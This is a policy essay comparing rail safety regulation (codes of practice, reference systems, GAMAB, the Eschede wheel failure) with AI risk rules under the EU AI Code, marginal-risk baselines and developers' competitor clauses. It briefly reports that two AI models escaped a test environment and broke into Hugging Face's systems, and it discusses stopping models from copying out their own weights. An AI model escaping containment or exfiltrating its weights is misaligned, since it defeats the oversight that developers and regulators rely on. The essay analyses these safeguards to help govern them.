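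The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (December 2026), Mätzler writes that the AI Office now expects developers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler's firm, which represents AI providers before the AI Office, had found its approach very cooperative until then.

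It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough people. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

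An incident in July had already raised doubts about how much the regulator knows. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to 高.

More staff and faster reporting would help the AI Office find out whether a developer follows its own criteria, but not whether those criteria are strict enough. An official who thinks a developer has set a tier too high can argue that the justification is inadequate, but has no common limit to cite.

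### Parts of AI practice that come closer to a rail code

The closest match is in the same chapter of the EU AI Code, in its rules for protecting model weights. The hazard is specific: someone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The European Commission lists measures against it, each with an objective. Among other things, developers must:

- keep a secure register of every device and location that stores the weights;
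- encrypt stored and transported weights, with at least 256-bit security;
- check at least every six months which people and programs have access;
- isolate models so that they cannot copy their own weights out.

If a developer deviates from a listed measure, it must use an alternative that achieves the same objective. This is very similar to the rail rule on deviations. It also gives an assessor something definite to check, namely whether the register exists.

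Presenting these measures as a code of practice makes the evidence for them look stronger than it is. Encryption and access controls have long records in ordinary computer security, but there is no comparable record of this combination protecting the weights of a frontier model. Attackers also adapt and look for gaps in the standard, so ten years without a theft would be weaker evidence about the eleventh year than ten years without a train door accident. For this reason, the most valuable measures may be those that test the defences directly, such as hiring specialists to attack the developer's own systems.

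Developers also have some discretion over the level of protection. They must defend against insiders and against outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing attack infrastructure. They need to defend against state-backed attackers only if they expect them. Even perfect security would not remove the risk from people who use the model through the developer's own service.

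For that risk, the EU AI Code gives examples of measures instead of requiring specific ones. A developer chooses whichever are appropriate, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring what users ask and what the model answers, or giving access only to vetted users at first. A rail-style rule would be more specific. It might require a filter for questions about biological weapons, name a set of test questions, and limit the share the filter may miss. Researchers would then have to show that filters within that limit prevent attacks in practice, which is much harder than measuring the share missed.

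The rules on testing models are more detailed. Test teams must try at least as hard as potential misusers to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and the code gives 20 business days as an example of sufficient time for most tests. These rules address the danger that a developer underestimates what its model can do. They make results more reliable and easier to compare, but they do not set a pass mark.

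International standards bodies have started with industrial equipment. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), technical report TR 5469, covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. In each case, the hazard is a machine that fails to protect people. Guarding an AI system with conventional software resembles the independent check on the door controller and may be the most practical of the three approaches for rail. But the document describes methods without setting requirements, and it does not cover a person who uses a chatbot to plan an attack.

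CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, have been working on standards for the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as AI in recruitment or in the safety components of machines. These standards could eventually work like rail codes, because a system that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to conform with the law. However, 高 reports that the EU has postponed the rules they would support to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The standards also concern particular uses of AI, while the catastrophic risks of a frontier model come from its general abilities.

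### Whether to write AI codes early

The experts who led the drafting of the EU AI Code's safety chapter called it the best framework of its kind in the world and a possible starting point for global standards. They were judging their own work, but there are good reasons to have a code before the science is settled. With a code, developers know what a regulator expects and can plan for it. They spend less on inventing procedures, and small companies can copy what large ones have tested. A common minimum also makes it harder for a company to move faster than its competitors by neglecting security.

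People come to trust a rail code by using it, so someone has to apply it before anyone can know how well it works. If several AI developers use the same measures and report failures in the same form, they can learn more from each incident than if each company has its own system. The EU AI Code also encourages improvement, since a developer's alternative method merits consideration for wider adoption if it achieves equal or better safety more efficiently.

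The main argument against early codes is that a company can comply fully without anyone knowing whether the risk has fallen. In rail, compliance ends the analysis, which is reasonable for a door standard with a long record. For an untested AI code, the same rule would legally protect companies for following measures that may not reduce risk. It could also discourage developers from looking for hazards its writers had not thought of.

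AI codes may also go out of date quickly. Twelve years passed between the 2011 edition of EN 50128 and its replacement. The drafters of the EU AI Code's safety chapter suggested a review about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. But all three models they named as the most advanced in July 2025 have since been superseded. Fixed numerical thresholds can become outdated quickly too. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. That threshold covered only a handful of models when the law passed, but the drafters cited estimates that it would cover hundreds within a few years.

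These objections apply mainly to a code's legal effect, which regulators can separate from its content. An AI regulator could require measures such as the weight security rules, or alternatives that are at least as safe, and still make developers analyse the remaining risk. It could lift that duty for a particular hazard once there is good evidence that the measures control it.

Because developers cannot wait to see whether a catastrophe happens, that evidence would have to come from smaller and more frequent failures, such as attempted thefts of model weights, dangerous questions that got past a filter, or models that escaped from a test environment. Developers would need to report these failures consistently, and researchers would need to show that preventing them makes a catastrophe less likely.

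## Comparing a new railway system with an existing one

If no suitable code of practice covers a hazard, a rail company may be able to point to an existing system that controls it. The operator in the door example did this with the device that stops a train from leaving with a door open. It had to show that the old trains were a fair comparison, but it did not have to calculate how often the hazard might occur.

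### Four conditions for a reference system

The European Commission lets a company use an existing system as a reference only if it meets four conditions:

- Its record in use shows an acceptable level of safety, and it would still qualify for approval in the country where the company is making the change.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- It runs under similar operating conditions.
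- It runs in a similar environment.

The second half of the first condition rules out systems that are still running only because an authority approved them long ago. Old coaches with doors that passengers can open while the train is at full speed may have had few accidents, but a company cannot cite them to justify new coaches with the same doors if the authority would no longer approve the design.

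The other conditions concern whether the existing system's record is relevant to the new one. A door lock that has worked for years in a mild climate may freeze in a cold one, and a lock on an intercity train opens far less often than one on a suburban train. The European Commission does not define "similar", so the company has to argue that the two systems are similar and the assessor has to judge that argument.

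If the existing system meets all four conditions, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable. The company then derives safety requirements for the new system from the existing system's safety analyses or safety record.

When a technical system must have a very low failure rate, the Office of Rail and Road considers the existing system's service record unlikely to be enough on its own. The new system must also meet the same safety requirements as the old one, including the same redundancy, engineering principles and quality processes. If the old door device had two independent sensors on each door, a new device with only one cannot rely on the old device's record, even if the sensor is the same model.

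### When the new system differs

Few new systems match an old one in every respect. Where they differ, the company must use a second reference system, a code of practice or an explicit estimate to show that the new system is at least as safe. If it cannot, it must add safety measures to deal with the differences, and identify them using a code or an estimate.

Suppose the old doors had a mechanical lock and the new ones have an electric lock that releases when the power fails. The company can still use the old trains as a reference for hazards that the lock does not affect. For the lock itself, the company might follow a recognised standard, estimate how often the power fails while the train is moving, or add a mechanical latch.

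The comparison depends on the company knowing how the new system differs from the existing one. STRMTG's *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the French authority for metro and tram safety, requires companies to justify their claim that the list of differences is complete. A company may use different reference systems for different parts of a new line, but STRMTG prefers as few as possible. It also wants particular attention to the interfaces between the parts, since parts that are each shown to be safe may not work safely together.

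### GAMAB in French law

In France, a new railway system as a whole must be at least as safe as existing ones. Engineers call this principle GAMAB ("globalement au moins aussi bon"), or GAME in more recent French texts, which replace "aussi bon" with "équivalent". According to *Mixing Mainline and Urban Systems* (Boucault, 2018), French law at the time applied the principle to metros and trams through a 2017 decree and to mainline railways through a 2006 decree.

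The 2017 decree protects passengers, staff and third parties, and it applies to new systems and to changes to existing ones. A company may use either the existing level of safety or the level that comparable systems provide as its baseline. If it uses the existing level, it must allow for improvements in accepted engineering practice. If it uses comparable systems, it must allow for experience with those systems in service.

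GAMAB sets a level of safety, and comparison with a reference system is only one way to show that a new system reaches it. STRMTG also accepts compliance with relevant technical rules and explicit risk analysis, so its three methods closely resemble the three principles in European law. But STRMTG is stricter about their order, since a company should use comparison only where no relevant technical rules exist.

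STRMTG also requires a reference system to have run for at least two years without an accident or near-accident that revealed a safety defect. The system should be in France or, failing that, in another EU country or one with equivalent rules. A company must normally compare a metro with a metro and a tram with a tram.

### Judging the total or each hazard

Under GAMAB, one risk may rise if others fall by more, because the principle applies to the system as a whole. The European rule on reference systems mostly applies to each hazard separately, so a design can pass one test and fail the other.

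Suppose a city wants to replace its tram-trains, which run on both tram tracks and main lines. Design A brakes harder than the existing vehicles, so it hits fewer pedestrians but makes more standing passengers fall. Design B brakes hard but more smoothly, but its new control system makes collisions between vehicles more likely. The table gives invented figures for deaths and serious injuries per year.

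| Hazard | Existing vehicles | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A standing passenger falls during braking | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Two vehicles collide | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Design A passes the GAMAB test because its total is lower, but it fails the hazard-by-hazard test because falls increase by 80%. Under the European rule, the company could not cite the existing vehicles as grounds for accepting the risk of falls. It would have to add handholds, soften the braking, or justify the higher figure in another way, such as an explicit risk estimate with a criterion that covers all hazards together.

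Design B has the lowest total but fails both tests. STRMTG distinguishes collective accidents, such as collisions, derailments and fires, from individual ones, such as hitting a pedestrian. It does not let a company offset a higher risk of collective accidents with a lower risk of individual ones, because collective accidents are more severe and the public is more averse to them.

Judging the total has the advantage of accepting a design that would hurt fewer people. But Design A also shifts some of the risk from pedestrians to passengers, and it passes only if both estimates are right. If its collisions with pedestrians caused 3.4 casualties a year instead of the estimated 2.5, the total would be 5.7, more than with the existing vehicles. In a hazard-by-hazard test, an optimistic estimate for one hazard cannot offset an increase in another. STRMTG itself thinks that figures alone cannot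 establish the safety of a whole transport system, because too many complex factors are involved.

### How much a clean record proves

A company that calls a system "proven in use" often means that a certain failure has never happened. How much this proves depends on how long the system has run. The calculation takes two lines:

1. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT).
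2. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%, so e^(−λT) = 0.05 and λ = ln(20)/T, or about 3/T.

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/T, the chance of seeing at least one failure in T hours would have been more than 95%. This rule gave the bound of one failure in 17 million hours for the trains that followed a code of practice. If there had been a single failure in T hours, the bound would be about 4.7/T.

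A short record can expose an obvious defect but little more. Thirty trams that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulate 240,000 hours in the two years that STRMTG requires. If there are no failures, the rule gives an upper bound of one failure in 80,000 hours. To support a rate of one failure in a billion hours, the strictest design target in European rail law, 1,000 trains each running 5,000 hours a year would need 600 years without a failure.

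A larger fleet gives a tighter bound per hour, but it also runs more hours in which something could fail. If a fleet of constant size has gone five years without a particular failure, the upper bound for the whole fleet is 3/5, or 0.6 failures a year. The record is therefore compatible with as many as one failure every 20 months, whether the fleet has ten trains or a thousand.

The company also has to count the hours and failures properly. The Office of Rail and Road asks for the number of unsafe failures, the number of units in use and their daily operating hours. The company can then check whether the system has failed more often than its original risk assessment predicted.

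Assuming a constant rate is a particular problem for parts that wear out. A thousand new wheels running for 1,000 hours each give the same T as one wheel running for a million hours, but they provide no evidence about what happens to an old wheel.

### Tram-trains in France

French tram-trains run through city streets as trams and then continue on main lines as trains, so two safety authorities have to approve them. According to Boucault, who advised the mainline authority on tram-trains, passenger trains and urban systems in France have historically had similar levels of risk. Each part of a combined system could therefore keep its own safety target without forcing a stricter one on the other.

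The separate records did not cover the hazards of joining the two networks. Tram tracks in the street often have grooved rails, which need different wheels from ordinary railway track. If an ordinary train strayed onto the tram tracks, it would derail. To prevent this, engineers can install a signalling device that checks the type of vehicle before the vehicle reaches the tram tracks. The device has to be on the main line, even though it prevents an accident on the tramway.

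The 2017 decree groups such measures into an "interlinking subsystem" with its own safety files. The company submits these files before the others, and both authorities must respect the resulting opinions.

The driver's cab was another difficulty, because mainline rules require it to withstand a collision, which takes thick front pillars, while a tram driver needs thin ones to see the street clearly. Previously, each authority reviewed the vehicle separately and could impose requirements that conflicted with the other's. Now the company gives both authorities the same file, and they review it at the same time and have to agree on a design.

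The safety target was the level already achieved by existing trains and trams, and engineers and authorities analysed what was new about combining them. Boucault describes the approval procedure but gives no accident figures, so the case is stronger evidence that the method was sound than that the combined system proved safe in operation.

### The wheel that broke at Eschede

On 3 June 1998 a German high-speed train derailed near Eschede and hit a road bridge, which collapsed. The accident killed 101 people. Investigators traced the accident to a wheel in the first carriage, according to LG Berlin (2002), the judgment in a compensation case brought by bereaved relatives. The wheel's tyre, the steel ring that runs on the rail, had broken more than five kilometres before the crash site.

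The wheel had a layer of rubber blocks between the tyre and the wheel body. Richard, Sander and colleagues report in *Numerical and Experimental Investigations on Fatigue Crack Growth in a Wheel* that trams and metros around the world had used such wheels for decades, partly to reduce noise. Engineers adapted the design to deal with noise and vibration on Germany's ICE trains, and it was approved for high-speed service in autumn 1992.

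The accident happened eleven years before the first version of the European regulation, so it is not a test of the present rules. The four conditions still explain why the tram record was weak evidence. The function was similar, but the operating conditions were very different. The train was travelling at about 200 km/h, far faster than a tram. *Why everything get broken* (Gietzelt, 2021) reports that the tyre had covered 1.8 million kilometres and gone through about 620 million load cycles. Under the present regulation, a company would have had to analyse these differences as deviations.

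It is less clear that an analysis would have prevented the accident. Richard and colleagues considered the break impossible to predict, and report that most experts judged even the worn tyre strong enough to resist fatigue. Kubota and Hirakawa (2009), in *The effect of rubber contact on the fretting fatigue strength*, similarly calculated a safety factor of more than 3.5 for a tyre worn to the same diameter. In a full-size test, a wheel did not crack after 20 million cycles at 280 kilonewtons, three and a half times the normal load. They also found no sign that friction between the rubber and the steel had weakened the tyre.

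These results count against the explanation that the wheel was obviously too weak. But 20 million cycles is only about 3% of the number the broken tyre had gone through. Such tests rely on the assumption that a wheel that survives enough cycles below a certain load will last indefinitely. That may not hold for a tyre with a small defect or after hundreds of millions of cycles. Gietzelt also notes that wear and uneven running increased the stress.

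Other engineers blamed the design, and the criminal trial did not settle the dispute. The German broadcaster DW reported that the defence had more than 1,000 pages of expert opinion that nobody could have foreseen the accident. The trial ended without a verdict in 2003, after the three defendants agreed to pay €10,000 each.

Even if nobody could have predicted where a crack would start, a suitable inspection might have found it before the tyre broke. In laboratory tests on the same steel, Richard and colleagues found that 30 millimetres of crack growth took more than 35 million cycles, or over 95,000 kilometres of travel. Looking at the outside of the wheel was not enough, because the crack grew from the inside of the tyre through about 80% of the cross-section.

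In 1997 Üstra, which runs Hanover's trams, found fatigue cracks in wheels of a similar design and warned other operators, including Deutsche Bahn, which ran the ICE. By Üstra's account, Deutsche Bahn replied that it had noticed no such problem on its own trains. A company that relies on another system's good record also needs to consider that system's later failures.

By then the wheels had run on ICE trains for about five years, which would have exceeded STRMTG's two-year minimum. But under the 3/T rule, even five years without a broken tyre would have been compatible with an average of one every 20 months. And since every tyre passes through low mileages before reaching high ones, only part of the total hours were run on worn tyres.

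Established equipment can also fail in unexpected ways. After a freight train derailed in northern Sweden in December 2023, investigators found a type of wheel damage that engineers had not known about, according to Chalmers' *Unusual wheel damage behind derailment on the Swedish Iron Ore Line*. An accident-free record is evidence of safety only under the combinations of load, wear and weather that have already occurred.

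### Inherited risk and missing comparisons

Even a perfect comparison shows only that a new system is no worse than an old one. The old system's risk may reflect what engineers could achieve decades ago, what passengers were used to or what governments were willing to pay for. The European Commission requires the reference system to have an "acceptable" level of safety but gives no separate figure for judging that level, so the company adopts an earlier decision about how much risk to tolerate.

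French law partly corrects for this by making companies take account of improvements in engineering practice. STRMTG also prefers recently built reference systems and rejects any with an unsatisfactory safety record, even if they are still running. These rules help where better practice already exists, but not if the whole industry has accepted too much risk.

The choice of comparison can also decide the result. Suppose a new tram line would cause two deaths over ten years where existing lines would cause one, but would prevent five road deaths because people would drive less. The line would be judged too dangerous if compared with other trams, but life-saving if compared with driving. STRMTG does not let companies count the safety benefit of people switching from cars, because this would steadily lower the safety of new trams. Whoever decides whether to compare an AI system with a human,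 an older model or a rival's model has similar power over the result.

The result also depends on the unit of comparison. If a new line has the same accident rate per train-hour as the old one but runs twice as many trains, it will have about twice as many accidents a year, so it will pass a comparison of rates but fail a comparison of yearly totals.

Repeated comparisons can let risk creep upwards. Each new system may become the reference for the next, and a two-year record is too short to reveal a small increase in rare accidents. If each of five successive generations were 10% riskier than the one before, the fifth would be 61% riskier than the original. Comparing every generation with the original would make the cumulative increase easier to detect, if good data on the original system still existed.

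Finally, some systems have no existing system to compare them with. STRMTG finds that this can happen even with trams, because the safety of a street crossing depends on local traffic, speeds and road users, so experience from one junction may not apply to another. For innovations and new designs without a reference system, the company must analyse the risks explicitly against a safety objective set beforehand.

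STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) explains that France has since extended GAMAB to automated road transport, such as driverless shuttles. Some of these vehicles have functions that no existing system shares and no technical standard covers. STRMTG wrote a separate method for them, the *Technical Guide for “GAME” demonstration for ARTS*. The company behind such a vehicle must still show that it is at least as safe as existing systems, but can no longer do so by citing the good record of a similar one.

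## Comparing an AI model with a human, an older model or a rival

Driverless vehicles may have no similar predecessor, but they do the same job as human drivers, so many engineers and regulators use human driving as the baseline. They say a car has a positive risk balance if it causes less harm than human drivers would have. A general-purpose AI model has no such obvious counterpart, so developers compare it with an older model, a competitor's model or a world without AI.

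### Driverless cars and human drivers

A German ethics commission set out the idea of a positive risk balance in 2017. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that the commission wanted authorities to license automated driving only if it was expected to do less harm than human driving. The risks that technology could not remove might then be acceptable. This criterion is in effect GAMAB with human drivers as the existing system, and Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues (2023) discuss it alongside GAMAB and MEM in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks*.

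*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds the same baseline in both the EU and the United Nations rules on automated driving. Only the EU rules tie the baseline to the conditions a car is designed for, such as particular roads or weather.

The comparison is possible because police record human crashes and governments estimate how far people drive. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

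Those percentages depend on how Waymo calculated the human figure:

- It used crashes and mileage from the areas where its cars operate, and left out motorways.
- It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The resulting human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, but only 1.95 in Phoenix.
- It raised the human injury figure because people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.
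- It counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Crashes in police data involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so confusing the two units would make a robotaxi look almost twice as dangerous.

Outsiders can check some of this because American companies must report their crashes to the federal government. But Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, point out that the public reports don't include mileage. Researchers can calculate a crash rate only if the company also publishes its mileage, as Waymo does.

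Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so death rates take longer to compare. Koopman and Widen put the American average at about one death per 74 million miles. If a fleet drove 271 million miles without a death, the 3/T rule would give an upper bound of one death per 90 million miles, only slightly better than the human average.

All these figures come from cars already on the road. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) therefore focuses on how a developer can tell before deployment whether a car will achieve a positive risk balance. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough to release, then uses the crash data to check that its method works.

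### Objections to a single net figure

Koopman and Widen consider a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient. They first object that "a human driver" is too vague a baseline. A company might compare a new car in fair weather with American cars in general, which are about 12 years old on average and are sometimes driven by drunk people or through snow. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest, so a claimed improvement of 10% could easily come from comparing different types of road. A 95% reduction like Waymo's is much harder to explain away.

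A favourable total can also hide a component that increases risk. Koopman and Widen give a hypothetical example in which automated cars cause 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because all of them have automatic emergency braking. The computer driver is worse than a person driving the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy, because the benefit of the brakes offsets the harm from the automation.

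Another objection is that a total doesn't show who gets hurt. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that automation cuts American road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but that every victim is a child in a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He expects the public to reject this. He proposes replacing the single total with several requirements that a car must meet separately. It must be no worse than human drivers overall, must not substantially raise the risk to any identifiable group, and must obey the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to. This is closer to judging each hazard separately than to GAMAB.

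Waymo's figures are a partial answer to this objection. The company reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists, so its passengers do not seem to be safer at the expense of people outside the car. But crash rates leave out some kinds of harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that San Francisco's fire department recorded 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. None of them definitively injured anyone, but a robotaxi that delays a fire engine can cause deaths without hitting anything.

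The most serious objection for AI in general is that every car in a fleet runs the same software. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but one faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it. Koopman adds that each update makes past data a less reliable guide to the future, so a fleet could have an excellent record until it receives a bad update.

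### Where the human comparison breaks down

Comparing a general-purpose model with a human does not work for catastrophic risk the way it does for cars, because there is no large body of accidents to count and no human equivalent of a model that millions of people use at once.

A car that drives better than a person is usually safer, but an AI model that plans experiments with dangerous pathogens better than a trained virologist may be more dangerous. Developers compare models with human experts on such tasks, but these comparisons measure capability, and a high score is a reason for stronger safeguards. Even a model that only equals the expert could raise the risk, because many people who would never find an expert willing to help could consult the model.

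### Safe reference models in the EU AI Code

The EU AI Code instead lets a developer compare a new model with an existing one. In Appendix 2, the European Commission first defines a "safe reference model". A model can have this status for a particular risk, such as cyberattacks, if it meets three conditions:

- It went on the market before the European Commission published the safety chapter, or it has been through the chapter's full risk assessment. In the latter case, the developer must have found its risks acceptable and sent the AI Office a report on it.
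- The developer that wants to use it as a reference knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model can then count as "similarly safe or safer" for the same risk if three further conditions hold. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way the model could cause the harm. Second, the model must score no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and risk-relevant capabilities, although the developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, there must be no other reason to suspect a material increase in risk, such as a known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. The developer must also leave a margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference.

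The status spares the developer some of the most demanding outside checks:

- It need not have independent experts test the model before release.
- It need not give independent evaluators free access to the model after release.
- It need not publish a summary of its report on the model.
- If the status covers every risk identified for the model, it need not send the AI Office an updated report every six months.

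The developer must still identify the model's risks, run the tests and explain in its report why both models meet the conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete everything it skipped.

These exemptions make sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already examined, because a second examination would probably find little. But they exclude the people most likely to notice if the developer's quick tests have underestimated the new model.

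### How the conditions compare with those in rail

The European Commission's rule for AI models resembles its rule for reference systems in rail, but asks for different evidence on nearly every point.

| | Rail reference system | Safe reference model under the EU AI Code |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the reference is safe | A record in use that shows an acceptable level of safety | A full assessment, or a place on the market before the chapter's publication; no minimum time in use |
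| Present standards | The system would still qualify for approval | No reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable |
| Functions and interfaces | Similar | Test scores no higher, apart from minor increases, and no known difference that materially raises the risk |
| Operating conditions and environment | Similar | No materially different way of causing the harm |
| Effect | The risk counts as acceptable | Fewer outside checks, but the developer must still decide whether the risk is acceptable |

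The biggest difference is the evidence for the reference. A rail company has to show that the old system has been safe in use, whereas an AI developer can rely on an assessment made before anyone used the reference model. For a rare catastrophe, a careful assessment may be better evidence than a short record of safe use. However, the developer makes that assessment itself, using a limit it has chosen under Measure 4.1.

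The EU AI Code came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can use any model on the market before that date as a reference without a full assessment, as long as they know enough about it and have no reason to think its risks unacceptable. This includes leading models such as o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In rail, by contrast, a system that would no longer qualify for approval cannot serve as a reference, however long it has been in service.

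In practice, the concession mostly helps developers of less capable models. A new frontier model that scores well above o3 cannot count as similarly safe, no matter how long o3 has been on the market.

The European Commission gives operating conditions less attention than they get in rail. Its list of differences that a developer must check includes capabilities, behaviour and safeguards, but not the tools a model can use or the number of people who use it. Two models could have identical test scores even if one only answers questions and the other can send emails and make payments for ten million people. A careful developer would see that the second could cause harm in new ways and would not claim the exemption, but a less careful one could argue that the difference was not "material".

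Under the AI rule, developers must update their reports after a serious incident or near miss with "a similar model", which the European Commission defines to include safe reference models. A near miss with the reference model should therefore prompt the developer to reconsider the new model as well.

### Whether a compared model can become a reference

In rail, risk can gradually rise if each new system becomes the reference for judging the next. The European Commission does not directly address whether this can happen under the EU AI Code, but the text suggests that it should not.

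Apart from the older models, a reference must have completed the full risk assessment. A model accepted by comparison has usually skipped some of it, such as the independent testing, so it presumably could not become a reference until its developer had completed the missing parts. The rule on lost status supports this reading, because a developer whose reference is no longer valid may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment.

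A developer could object that a model that properly used the exemption from independent testing has still completed the full process required of every model before release, because the exemption is part of that process. This reading is possible, but it would allow a chain of models in which independent experts had tested only the first, or none if the chain began with a model from before July 2025. The AI Office could settle this by stating that a model accepted by comparison cannot serve as a reference until its developer has completed every part of the process that was skipped.

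Even then, the reference level could rise, because a more capable model that passes a full assessment becomes a valid reference at whatever level of risk its developer accepted.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Outside the EU AI Code, AI companies also compare models, usually in terms of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, contrasts marginal risk with absolute risk, which is the total amount of risk. It describes several possible baselines, including a world without AI models, the models available at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

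As in rail, the choice of comparison can decide the result. The table uses invented figures for the annual chance of a major biological attack. With the new model on the market, that chance is 2.1%.

| Baseline | Chance per year without the new model | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.0% | 1.1 percentage points |
| Models available in 2023 | 1.1% | 1.0 percentage points |
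| When the company released its previous model | 1.7% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Today, with a competitor's similar model available | 2.0% | 0.1 percentage points |

If the company allows an increase of half a percentage point, the model fails against the first two baselines and passes against the other two, even though the model and the danger to the public are the same in all four rows.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (2025), Alaga and Chen distinguish pre-AI baselines, which leave out modern AI (for instance by assuming the technology of 2023), from post-AI baselines, which include the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which they used. Readers may therefore not know whether "little additional risk" means little more risk than an internet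 search poses or little more than a competitor's dangerous model poses.

### Safety policies that refer to competitors

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks for frontier AI. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The clauses below were in force at that time.

| Company | How the policy took other models into account |
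|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of its capability thresholds without equivalent measures |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | It might adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model reached the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
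| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to publicly available research and tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's release, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the American government for regulation.

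Such clauses can change quickly. In 2023 Anthropic said it would loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. It adopted the broader wording in October 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its use of certain safeguards might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept others with a similar meaning.

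Williams and colleagues mention GAMAB as a precedent for judging risk by comparison, but competitor clauses use the opposite kind of reference. Under GAMAB, a French tram company must choose a reference that is acceptably safe. Anthropic's clause applied the comparison when a competitor's conduct posed "a serious risk for the world", so the reference was a model that Anthropic itself would have considered insufficiently protected. Williams and colleagues write that it is hard to imagine an airline convincing a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor has killed more people.

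The EU AI Code rarely lets a developer use a competitor's model as a safe reference, because the developer seldom knows enough about it. However, the European Commission does allow one comparison with competitors. A model is exempt from the rules on protecting weights if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. So when a company publishes the weights of a stronger model, other companies may stop protecting the weights of their weaker ones. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the code permits similar reasoning about other safeguards.

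### How small increases add up

Suppose a company may release a model that is up to 10% riskier than the one before, and uses the full allowance each time. After 12 such releases, the risk is 1.1^12, or about 3.1 times the original. If the original model had a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the twelfth model after it would have a chance of about one in 320, although no single increase looked large.

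A company that releases four models a year would take three years to reach that point. Three companies that each release four models a year could reach it in one year if they took turns and compared each new model with the riskiest one on the market. A company could also split a 33% increase across three releases, each of which would pass. The rail test of additionality is meant to prevent this by counting recent small changes together.

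A fixed baseline would stop the drift. If regulators measured every model against the same original model, they would allow the first 10% increase in risk but not the next. A cap would be less strict. For example, regulators could allow successive 10% increases until the risk reached 1.5 times the original.

| Release | 10% above the previous model | No more than 10% above the original | 10% steps with a cap of 1.5 |
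|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4th | 1.46 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| 8th | 2.14 | 1.10 | 1.50 |
| 12th | 3.14 | 1.10 | 1.50 |

A fixed baseline is harder to maintain than it appears from the table. Developers would have to keep the original model so that they could run new tests on it. Its risk may also rise after release if people find ways to get more capability out of it, or fall if better vaccines make a biological attack less deadly. A regulator would have to decide whether the baseline is the original's risk at release or its risk today. Since models are becoming more capable, nearly every new one would fail the comparison unless its safeguards improved enough to compensate, which is arguably how the rule should work.

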